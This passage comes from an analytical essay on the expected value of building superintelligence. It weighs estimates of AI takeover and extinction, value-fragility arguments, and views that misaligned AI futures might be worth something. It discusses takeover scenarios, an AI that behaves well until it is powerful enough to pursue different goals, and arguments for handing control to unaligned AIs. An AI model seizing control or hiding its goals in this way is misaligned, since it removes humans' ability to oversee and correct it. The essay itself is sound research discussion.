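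In the third scenario, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem turns up tomorrow and takes everything. Soares is very unsure what would follow. He expects most such futures to be Pretty Good or one of the two kinds of Meh, and thinks they would on average be much better than an empty universe.

In the fourth scenario, humans go on indefinitely without superintelligence. Soares thinks stronger rivals would probably overrun them. He gives a 50% chance to evolved aliens taking over, 30% to misaligned AI that aliens built, and 20% to humans keeping control. The percentages in the table apply only if humans keep control, so Strong Utopia under human control has a probability of about 0.2 × 14%, or a little under 3%. If misaligned AIs built by aliens are as likely to lead to Unconscious Meh as Soares expects human-built ones to be, they add 0.3 × 90% = 27 percentage points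 to the probability of that outcome.

Soares guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using a fully aligned one, and this guess depends heavily on the chance that stronger aliens overrun humanity. If nobody ever did, his 14% chance of Strong Utopia would by itself contribute at least 0.14 × 0.95, or 13%, of the potential value, which is less than a tenfold loss. With the aliens included, that contribution falls below 3%. Anyone who thinks we are unlikely to meet stronger aliens should put S considerably higher than Soares does, even if they accept all his other numbers.

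Sorting by value would satisfy the rule for dividing outcomes if each bin were narrow, but some are very wide. Weak Utopia starts just under 95% of the potential value and could extend down to a thousandth of it or less, depending on how much better the best minds are than happy humans. If we score Strong Utopia at 1 and a typical Weak Utopia at 0.5, the top two bins give humans alone an expected value of about 0.48. If a typical Weak Utopia is worth 0.001, they give about 0.14. Weak Dystopia is also too wide, running from slightly worse than nothing to nearly the worst that physics allows. Users must also define "good" for themselves, so two people who give identical percentages may have different futures in mind.

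### Separate probabilities for takeover, death and ruin

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, noticed that people who asked him for the probability of "doom" were asking about several different events. In 2023 he gave separate probabilities for three of them.

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for a takeover by AIs that humans build and 7 for a later one by AIs that those AIs build. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He put 46% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within those ten years. That figure is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. He said these were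 best guesses that varied from day to day.

On these numbers, most people would survive for at least the ten years in roughly half of the takeovers. An analyst who treats "takeover" and "extinction" as interchangeable will therefore get the probability of one of them wrong by about a factor of two.

The probabilities also affect G, the value that the two-outcome formula gives to all futures without a takeover. Those futures have a combined probability of 78% here, but 24 of those 78 points are mass death or some other permanent failure. So even without a takeover, there is a 31% chance that the future is ruined, and the remaining 69% may not all be near-best. If the ruined futures are worth 0 and the others average 100, G is 69.

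Christiano has since become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That statement is about loss of control, so applying it to the number for deaths would be a mistake.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys covering a range of outcomes come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability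 among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), good on balance, more or less neutral, bad on balance, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

In 2023, 2,704 people answered this question. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The mean was 9%, down from 14% a year earlier, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. The median for an extremely good outcome was 10%, half the 2016 figure. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

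The choice between median and mean matters in an expected-value calculation because the medians for the five options need not add up to 100%. A 2019 survey of 524 researchers by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, found medians of 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, from extremely good to extremely bad. These total 75%, so they don't form a probability distribution. Means do add up to 100%, but a few very worried respondents can pull the mean for extremely bad outcomes well above the typical respondent's estimate.

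Some polls are even harder to use because they report the share of people who expect each outcome, not the probability people give it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews, in which 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be very or fairly good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. The 9.7% figure could be true even if all 103 researchers gave a catastrophe the same 30% chance, as long as they differed on which outcome was most likely. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did obtain probabilities in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and their respondents gave about a one in three chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.

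AI Impacts published the newest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The questions have stayed almost identical from year to year, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. The most quoted results come from a separate set of questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer to the general version was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

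AI Impacts itself treats these answers as rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and 10% of those invited in 2024. In 2023, respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, which counts against the common suspicion that worried people are more likely to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such samples may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It also warns that different wordings can produce substantially different results.

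Even perfectly reliable answers would not give us M, because the questions merge outcomes that some evaluators need to keep apart. "Extinction or disempowerment" covers both a world where everyone is dead and one where eight billion people live comfortably but decide nothing important. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The wording probably explains some of the gap between these answers and those about "extinction or disempowerment", but it can't explain all of it, because the samples and time limits also differ.

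The five-way question is also about the impact on humanity, so even an impartial respondent could put a flourishing AI civilisation that had killed all humans under "extremely bad". "Extremely good" includes both a wonderful society confined to the solar system and a near-best use of the whole reachable universe. On the linear view, the second is more than 20 billion times as valuable as the first.

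### Nine outcomes

Judging by Christiano's three numbers, a list of outcomes seems better organised around three questions: who ends up in control, what happens to the people alive at the time, and what becomes of the rest of the universe. An answer to one doesn't settle the others.

Control comes in degrees. Vinding observes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that a democratic government is mostly in power in its society, and that even the government of North Korea falls well short of absolute power. Similarly, an AI could run most of an economy while humans could still replace it. In the table below, a misaligned AI is in control only if it has the lasting power to decide what happens to the reachable universe and humans cannot take that power back. An AI that governs on humanity's behalf counts as human control, so Tegmark's benevolent dictator could belong in the top row.

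| Outcome | Who is in control | What happens to living people | What fills the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | Humans, or AIs acting for them | They live long and well | Flourishing minds, with most of the feasible value achieved |
| Disappointing human future | Humans, or AIs acting for them | They live well | Large settlements that miss most of the feasible value |
| Permanent dictatorship | One person or a small group, through obedient AI | Most survive without power | Whatever the rulers want |
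| Humanity without superintelligence | Humans | They live and die much as people do now | Little or nothing from Earth, unless humans settle space slowly |
| Barren takeover with survivors | Misaligned AI | Some or all live on in a small part of the universe | Machinery that feels nothing |
| Barren takeover without survivors | Misaligned AI | They die | Machinery that feels nothing |
| Flourishing AI civilisation | Misaligned AI | They die or live on | Conscious AIs, or beings they create, with good lives |
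| Astronomical suffering | Usually misaligned AI, possibly humans | They die, live on or suffer too | Minds in agony, in vast numbers |
| Extinction without takeover | Nobody | They die in a war, pandemic or other disaster | Nothing, unless another species or civilisation takes humanity's place |

M is the average over the four outcomes that misaligned AI can produce, and G covers the first three rows plus any suffering that humans cause. S starts from humanity without superintelligence but must also include some chance of dictatorship and of extinction. Extinction without takeover belongs partly to G, since building AI might start a war that kills everyone, as in Christiano's 9% estimate.

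Which rows an analyst can merge depends on her values and on what she can do. On a strictly impartial view, the two barren takeovers are nearly equal in value, because a few billion survivors are very few compared with the lives the reachable universe could hold. Someone who counts only living people would place them almost as far apart as any two rows can be, and would need to split the flourishing AI civilisation into a version where people die and one where they live. A funder who can only reduce the chance of pandemics can treat all four takeover outcomes as one class, as long as avoiding a pandemic doesn't change which kind of AI takes over later. A developer choosing what to train into an AI can't merge these outcomes, because the choice may shift probability between a flourishing AI civilisation and astronomical suffering.

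## Why a misaligned AI's future might be worth nothing

Soares gave Unconscious Meh about a 90% chance if humans deploy a misaligned superintelligence. Justifying an estimate that high requires a reason to think an AI with the wrong goals would miss nearly everything worth having, even if its makers tried to give it good goals. The usual reason is value fragility, which rests on a four-step argument.

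1. Human values have many parts, such as pleasure, friendship, novelty, freedom and contact with reality.
2. Training puts only some of these parts into the AI's goals.
3. A powerful AI pushes the parts outside its goals to an extreme, because it can always use the resources for something it does want.
4. Losing one part may ruin the whole.

### Minds with one part missing

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it inherits human morality in detail. He imagined minds that lack just one part of human values. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that values feelings, but not what the feelings are about, might give itself the sense of making a discovery or helping a friend without ever doing either. A mind that values everything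 except experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this last case is possible. He didn't think every such loss would destroy most of the future's expected value, but *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as parts whose individual loss would.

In response to the objection that this view treats only a human sort of future as good, Yudkowsky said that he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could never understand, but that such a galaxy won't appear unless something powerful wants it to. Most possible goals wouldn't produce one. Any competent agent explores for a while, because it may find a better way to get what it wants. Once further exploration is unlikely to be worth the time and resources, the agent repeats the best method it has found. On this account, the human wish for novelty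 for its own sake is an accident of evolution, and a more intelligent mind has no particular reason to share it.

Yudkowsky said the full defence would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay mostly states his conclusion and illustrates it. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the discussion below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had read all of those posts and still disagreed. Another commenter agreed that relentless pursuit of a badly chosen goal would make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

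### What happens to the parts an AI ignores

The third step has some mathematical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. They make these assumptions:

- The human's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up resources, so the world can hold only so much of everything together.
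- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's objective never changes and rises with every attribute it mentions. The robot keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest feasible one, or forever if there is no highest.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward its score. Its score would go up, so the state would not be final.

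A minimum might still be tolerable, so their second theorem addresses how bad things can get. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually bring the human down to that level or below if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough and the set of feasible states above any given level of utility is compact. Compact here roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, there is some incomplete objective that the robot can pursue while regularly returning the human to an acceptable level.

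Neglecting one attribute can lose far more utility than improving another gains. Suppose the human's utility is a + b, where a and b are two attributes of the world, and resources limit eᵃ + eᵇ to 2. In the best world, both attributes are 0, so utility is 0. A robot that maximizes only a will drive b to its minimum, but a can never rise above about 0.69. If the minimum of b is −10, utility ends near −9.3, and if the minimum is −1,000, it ends near −999.3. But if b can't fall below −1, the human loses only about 0.5.

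Utility is a plain sum in this example, so no attribute is essential to the value of the others, but omitting one can still cause enormous losses. The size of the loss depends on how bad the omitted attribute can get. The number of friendships in the universe can't fall below zero, whereas the amount of suffering has no obvious upper limit. An AI that ignored suffering might produce something much worse than an empty universe. The theorem gives a reason to expect M to be low, but no special reason to expect it to be zero.

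Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can gain if the robot leaves the omitted attributes as they are, or if the human can keep revising the objective and the robot doesn't change the world too fast or waste resources. After a takeover, humans can no longer revise the objective.

### Goals that are right only in familiar cases

An AI's goals could include every part of human values and still get some of them wrong. Whether this leads to disaster depends on where the errors are large. If the AI scores every possible future within 0.05 of its true value, the future it picks can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the AI scored its pick at least as high as the best future and neither score was off by more than 0.05. Optimising harder can't push the loss above 0.1. A nearly correct goal can therefore produce a worthless future only if its errors are small in the situations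 that training covers but large in some future the AI can reach.

Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect errors like that. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and its "extremal" version concerns what happens when an optimiser moves far outside the familiar range. In *An even deeper atheism*, the writer Joe Carlsmith calls this version the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong goal may track true value well in ordinary situations, but a superintelligence searches a vastly larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it does, a future's top score on the wrong goal is no evidence about its true value, and we should expect that future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would find worthless.

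Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) get further by stating precise conditions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with two simpler agents. One acts at random, like an untrained robot that falls over, and leaves the world about as good as it was. The other competently maximises a random objective and makes the world nearly worthless. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of those two outcomes.

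To keep outcomes above the safety threshold, the objective must contain at least D/a bits of information about what its designers want. Here a is the average chance that a capable agent could achieve the easiest outcome if it tried, and D measures the gap between the threshold and the value produced by maximising a random objective. (Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one whose chance of heads equals the threshold and one whose chance equals the value from a random objective plus half a standard deviation.) D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It is divided by a because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the agent needs backup plans.

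Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would be prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that an agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. But the formula can give much smaller numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, a random objective yields a millionth (including the half standard deviation), and a is also a millionth, then D is about 9 bits and the bound is about 9 million bits. That is roughly one megabyte, far less than the text used to train a language model. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and an outcome that takes a long description isn't necessarily rare in this sense.

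The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the bound could still be very large. But if people's preferences follow patterns that extend across those groups, an AI could learn a lot from a little data. The theorem makes the fragility argument more precise, but it doesn't settle how many bits human values need.

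### Multiplying the parts or averaging them

The fourth step is about the evaluator's values, so no theorem about AI can establish it. Suppose value has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. The table compares an AI that gets every part 70% right with one that gets nine parts completely right and leaves out the tenth.

| How the parts combine | All ten at 0.7 | Nine at 1, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.03 | 0 |
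| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's examples belong in the right-hand column because each removes a part completely. Anyone who agrees that an endlessly repeated experience is worthless has a reason to reject the average. But the examples don't help us choose between the product and the geometric mean, because both give zero. If training produces moderate errors everywhere instead of one total omission, that choice changes the calculated value of the future by a factor of about 25.

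The product and the geometric mean rank outcomes that are certain in the same order, so they can differ only over gambles. Under the product, a civilisation with every part at 0.7 is worth giving up for a 3% chance of a perfect one and a 97% chance of extinction, whereas under the geometric mean the chance of perfection would have to exceed 70%. Someone who finds the first gamble absurd should not use the product, even if they agree with Yudkowsky about boredom.

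The product also depends on how many parts the evaluator counts. If she divides each of the ten parts in two and scores all twenty at 0.7, the product falls from 0.03 to 0.0008, although the future hasn't changed. The geometric mean and the average both stay at 0.7.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

Even if an AI's projects looked pointless to humans, they might have some value if the AI enjoyed them. Soares thinks this is unlikely. He gave a 90% probability that, out of hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious, though he added that this estimate might be too extreme.

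Soares's main reason is that powerful optimisation doesn't require experience. He imagines a time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe unless a chosen outcome occurs. If it were set to produce paperclips, it would eventually hit on a sequence of actions that fills space with paperclip factories, without thinking or feeling anything. Soares suspects that human consciousness came from contingent details of how brains evolved, including some kind of shortcut in how they represent things, and that AI training is unlikely to reproduce those details. He also warns that people readily see minds in stick figures and natural phenomena, so feeling that a clever machine must be conscious is weak evidence that it is.

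The time machine shows that intelligence without experience is possible in principle. It provides little evidence about how often this would occur in systems that people would actually build, and Soares acknowledges that he hasn't set out the theory of consciousness behind his number. The number also implies a higher chance of conscious AIs than it seems to. If half of all superintelligences would be conscious in the 10% of cases where he is wrong, the overall chance that a given one is conscious is between 5% and 6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that he is wrong. An unconscious AI could also create conscious beings, so whether the AI itself is conscious doesn't determine M.

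Soares also ranks misaligned AI well below evolved aliens, and aliens well below humans. Evolution selected both aliens and humans for leaving descendants over many generations, often in societies. He expects the resulting drives to overlap more with human values than the drives produced by training an AI to be as capable as possible. He thinks rewarding AIs for reproducing wouldn't fix this, because AIs and animals differ in too many other ways. A comment in *What is human morals and metamorals?* similarly rates the chance of something like pleasure and pain as high for evolved aliens and medium for a paperclip maximiser, and the chance of a human kind of boredom as medium for aliens and low for the maximiser.

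Overlap with human values could also make things worse, since a species that cares about conscious minds is better able to torment them. Soares expects the overlap to help on balance but says he could easily be wrong. He thinks most alien species may be unconscious, and humans might still, on reflection, value an unconscious civilisation with a rich history and culture. So on his view, a lack of consciousness isn't enough by itself to make a future worthless. He expects AI futures to be worthless because he expects them to be simple and repetitive as well as unconscious.

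### Faces without noses

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) challenges the premise that a superhuman AI's goals would lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Grace argues that Yudkowsky's examples delete parts of human values, such as boredom, while AIs that learn from data tend to make smaller errors. She compares values to faces, which don't look normal without a nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, people might forget boredom when they try to write down human values from memory. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after deep learning had changed how AIs learn.

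Grace also argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Letting an AI with goals inside that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide it. How good that human's future would be is a separate question. Grace asks for a concrete example of a goal close enough to human values that training could plausibly produce it, yet disastrous if an AI pursued it.

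Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommender system shows that giving an attribute too little weight can do much less harm than leaving it out. The designer wants to maximise the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, so the best result gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An AI that ignores diversity and well-being drives both to zero and ends with a total of about 14.1. An AI that gives those two half their proper weight ends with about 19, or 95% of the best total.

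Changing the resource limit shows why people can still disagree about the half-weight case. Suppose adding a unit of any attribute always takes the same amount of resources, and the four attributes can total at most 20. The AI then puts everything into revenue and engagement, because they have the higher weights. The total is still 20, so a designer who adds up the attributes has lost nothing, but one who multiplies them has lost everything because two of them are at zero.

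Defenders of fragility reply to Grace that image generators produce typical faces, while a maximiser would search all possible images for the one with the highest score. Accuracy on typical images doesn't guarantee accuracy on extreme ones, which is the extremal Goodhart worry again. Another reply is that training might produce an AI that has quite different goals but behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue them. Grace accepts that if this happens, the AI's goals could be arbitrarily far from what its makers intended.

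Yudkowsky, quoted by Carlsmith, adds that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs as it gets smarter, but nothing similar corrects goals that fit the training examples and diverge elsewhere. He has also claimed that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, mutating it would make the value of the resulting future fall rapidly. That would answer Grace directly, since it concerns small changes, but it is an assertion about a specification nobody has. Grace's analogy is also incomplete, because learning to produce human-like outputs doesn't show what an AI would do with unlimited power.

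Grace's other objections mostly concern p. She thinks many AIs may pursue goals without maximising anything, like a system that helps a supermarket chain make money but has no interest in taking over the world to do it. Others may care only about the near future, and so have little reason to gather resources for later. Marklund and colleagues' model also suggests that moderation helps, since even a little information about the designer's wishes can make the world better if the agent optimises weakly enough. But M is the value of the future given a takeover, and AIs with modest or short-term goals are less likely to take over. The AIs that do take over will tend to be more ambitious, and the fragility argument is strongest for ambitious AIs.

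### An AI that gives half the universe to something good

The argument so far assumes that a misaligned AI would use the whole universe in much the same way. But an AI with mixed goals might devote about half the reachable universe to welfare and half to something worthless, and leave a few planets to ordinary human life. Its goals would be badly wrong, yet on the linear view the future would still achieve about half of the feasible value.

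This counterexample works even for someone who multiplies the parts of value. A galaxy with no friendship in it may be worthless, but that doesn't spoil a flourishing galaxy somewhere else. If multiplication applies inside each civilisation and the results add up across space, then

M/G = (share of resources × quality of use), summed over all the AI's projects

taking G here as the value of using everything well. The mixed AI scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An AI that uses the whole universe in one way, with ten parts at 0.7, scores 1 × 0.03 = 0.03. Someone who takes the product view should therefore prefer an AI that does exactly the right thing with 5% of the universe to one that gets everything moderately wrong.

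Whether an AI would divide the universe depends on how much it values each additional galaxy of the same kind. Suppose it gains 51 points for each galaxy of paperclips and 49 for each galaxy of happy minds. It will make every galaxy into paperclips, even though it values the two almost equally. But if it has diminishing returns and maximises √x + √y, where x is the share for paperclips and y the share for happy minds, it splits the universe evenly. If it gives happy minds a tenth of the weight, maximising √x + 0.1√y, they get about 1%. That is still about 200 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and it makes M a hundredth of G. With a 99% chance of takeover, that ratio was enough for takeover futures to supply about half the value of building superintelligence.

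A sceptic can reply that a single AI in full control has nobody to compromise with, so it may settle on one goal. But its goals might be mixed, because the people who build AIs want different things, and some of those differences could survive in the AI's values even if training goes wrong. Neither side has much evidence about how a superintelligence would allocate galaxies.

The fragility argument is therefore strongest for an evaluator who multiplies the parts of value within each civilisation and values resources linearly. Even then, it holds only if the AI spends nearly everything on projects that lack an essential part or get many parts moderately wrong. If she uses the geometric mean instead of the product, M is still close to zero when a part is missing, but not when the errors are moderate. If she averages the parts, M is close to zero only when the AI misses nearly all of them. And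 if her scale is bounded, even a few well-used star systems can keep M close to G, so long as the AI creates nothing bad elsewhere. A pure paperclip maximiser's future is worth nothing under any of these choices, because it scores zero on every part. The choices matter for AIs that get something right, and Grace and Soares disagree most about how common those would be.

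## Why a misaligned AI's future might be worth something

A misaligned AI might get part of human values right, or have good values of its own, and either would raise M above zero. In a 2018 essay, Christiano gave two reasons why the outcome might be good if AIs built by humans spread through the universe and achieved their goals. The AIs might be aligned, in which case their success would also be humanity's, or they might be unaligned but have goals worth achieving in their own right. Christiano worked mostly on the first possibility but thought the second was a plausible Plan B. His very uncertain guess was that Plan B would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building an unaligned AI, and he said more thought could move that figure to zero or above 90%.

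If an unaligned AI would otherwise be worth nothing, this guess makes M a quarter of G. Christiano set a much higher standard for deliberately choosing such an AI. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. With extinction at 0 and an aligned future at 1, a good successor's future has to be worth more than 0.9, so an AI's future could have considerable value and still be a bad choice.

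### Sympathy for an AI is weak evidence about its future

Christiano separates two properties an AI might have. It might be a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, for example because it can suffer. It might also have goals that would be good to achieve. An AI that suffered whenever profits fell would deserve some consideration, but a universe devoted to raising profits could still be nearly worthless. The goals matter more for the far future because they determine what happens to all the resources.

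Christiano worried that compassionate people would slide from caring about AIs' welfare to welcoming whatever AIs chose to do. He thought they were picturing AIs as children who grow up and make their own strange kind of art. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit, though he didn't think either analogy was close. Developers will also be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic. An AI with PepsiCo's goals might then be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who objected to giving it the universe would look like a moral monster.

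He acknowledged the opposite risk, that humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve their sympathy. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity. This is a reason to be careful about which AIs to build, but it doesn't establish what those AIs would do with a galaxy.

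### Cooperation between civilisations

Christiano's case for welcoming some unaligned AIs starts from the golden rule: he wants to help people who can never repay him, because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens. Humans came first, so they could refuse to build any AI they can't align. But if alignment is very hard, insisting on it might carry a serious risk of extinction, or of an AI that nobody would be happy with, so a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand control to an unaligned AI. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilisations as humanity. Since there are almost certainly differences, he found the real situation very confusing.

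He made the idea concrete with a plan that he described as implausible:

1. Simulate an Earth-like planet, restarting until evolution produces intelligent life and a civilisation.
2. When the civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, test whether its members are "nice", meaning that they too would hand over to a simulated civilisation sooner than risk extinction.
3. If they pass, show them the real world and give them control.

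The newcomers would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological humans. Ecological collapse wouldn't threaten them, and they would have an easier alignment problem than humans do, because they would think nearly as fast as the AIs they built. If every civilisation followed the plan, each would give up its own world and gain another, and none would have to take the 10% risk of extinction. Without the test, mean civilisations would keep their own worlds and also gain other people's. If only a tenth of civilisations passed, the search would take ten times the resources.

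People also have a selfish reason to take part. Those deciding whether to run such a simulation can't be sure that they aren't inside one, with somebody else testing them. If they are, their willingness to hand over control gets them out.

Christiano conceded that the plan was "completely insane", and commenters raised a more specific problem. A civilisation that would hand control to anybody is no better than a random one, so the testers have to check whether the aliens would test their own successors properly, and whether those successors would do the same. The testers can't simulate the whole chain, because each civilisation would then have to be smaller than the one simulating it. They would have to predict the aliens' behaviour from partial simulations, which one commenter thought might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could run a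 great many tests, on aliens no smarter than the testers.

Even if he is right about that, the argument applies to minds that evolved roughly as humans did and then passed a test of character. An AI that emerged from training and seized power would meet neither condition. Christiano himself concluded that people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build one that would probably be a good successor, because an aligned AI leaves them time to think before they do anything irreversible.

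### Whether a good successor is aligned after all

Several readers objected that Christiano had only described another way for an AI to be aligned. They argued that if people would gladly give the universe to a simulated civilisation, they must expect its values to be close enough to their own. On this view, the future of a supposedly unaligned AI is good if and only if the AI is in fact aligned.

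Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, an AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator likes them is aligned, and an AI that pursues excellent goals of its own isn't. The objectors care whether the AI actually does what people would want. Forethought, discussing whether to hand the future to AIs that pursue the good, notes that on many philosophical views, whatever is objectively valuable is what people would want if they were ideally reflective. For those who still fear an alien result, it suggests a deal in which current values govern the region around Earth and distant space is used to produce as much value as possible.

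Whether we call a takeover by an AI with good goals "aligned" or "misaligned" doesn't change the expected value of building superintelligence, as long as we use the label consistently. Suppose an aligned future is worth 100, the chance of takeover (p) is 0.2, and a tenth of takeovers lead to futures that are also worth 100, while the rest are worth nothing. Then the average value of a takeover (M) is 10, and building is worth 80 + 2 = 82. If we relabel the good takeovers as aligned, p falls to 0.18, M falls to 0, and building is still worth 0.82 × 100 = 82. It would be a mistake to combine a p of 0.2, which includes every AI that seizes control against its makers' wishes, with an M of 0, which leaves out the ones with good goals.

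### Barnett's case that alignment may be neutral

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) questions whether G is larger than M at all. He considers total utilitarianism, a version of the impartial view on which the best future is the one with the most welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. This view gives human preferences no special weight. An unaligned AI would also have preferences and satisfy them, so by this standard, changing its preferences to match ours isn't obviously an improvement. Barnett thinks alignment clearly matters for people alive today and for anyone who wants the human species to continue, but these reasons are separate from the total utilitarian case.

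Alignment would still matter to a total utilitarian if it made conscious minds more likely. Barnett sees little reason to think it does, because aligned and unaligned AIs would probably go through similar pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of mostly human writing. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. And most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, which a machine could also do. Soares would reply that powerful optimisation doesn't require consciousness.

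An odd goal doesn't make a life worthless. Barnett points out that wanting a luxury wristwatch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, and that people get satisfaction from their watches. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might enjoy its work in the same way.

Barnett also disputes the idea that humans would set out to fill the universe with happy lives. Few humans are total utilitarians. When people breed conscious creatures in large numbers, they do so mostly for food. They would rather preserve wild habitats than intervene in them for the animals' sake, so an aligned AI might leave matter untouched that an unaligned AI would use to run conscious minds. Barnett expects humans with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs serving them were conscious would depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs did the work more efficiently,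 just as it would after a takeover. He concludes that the value of alignment for a total utilitarian is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral.

### What his critics replied

The most detailed reply on the forum came from the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. He argued that nearly all value will come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create good lives, and very little from the by-products of economic activity. Suppose humans spend 1% of their computing power on creating the best lives they can, and this produces a thousand times as much welfare per computer as ordinary work does. The 1% contributes 10 units of welfare and the other 99% contributes 0.99, so the altruistic share accounts for 91% of the total, and what the typical human wants hardly affects it.

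Greenblatt argued that the altruists' share might also grow through trade. If 90% of people compete for status through things like land on Earth, they may have little use for distant galaxies, and the altruistic 10% could buy those galaxies from them cheaply. He also expects thoughtful humans to converge on values fairly close to his own after long reflection. He expects less such convergence from AIs, because current training may give them messy and specific goals.

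Barnett answered that an AI that selfishly gives itself intense pleasure adds as much to total happiness as one that gives the same pleasure to others. But as Greenblatt pointed out, a selfish being has little reason to create more beings, and ten billion people enjoying themselves would use only a tiny part of the reachable universe. Barnett replied that unaligned AIs might be far more numerous than humans. Greenblatt wasn't convinced, and thought the AIs were more likely to want certain outcomes in the world than certain experiences for themselves. If so, AIs that took over could fill the universe with their projects without anyone enjoying them.

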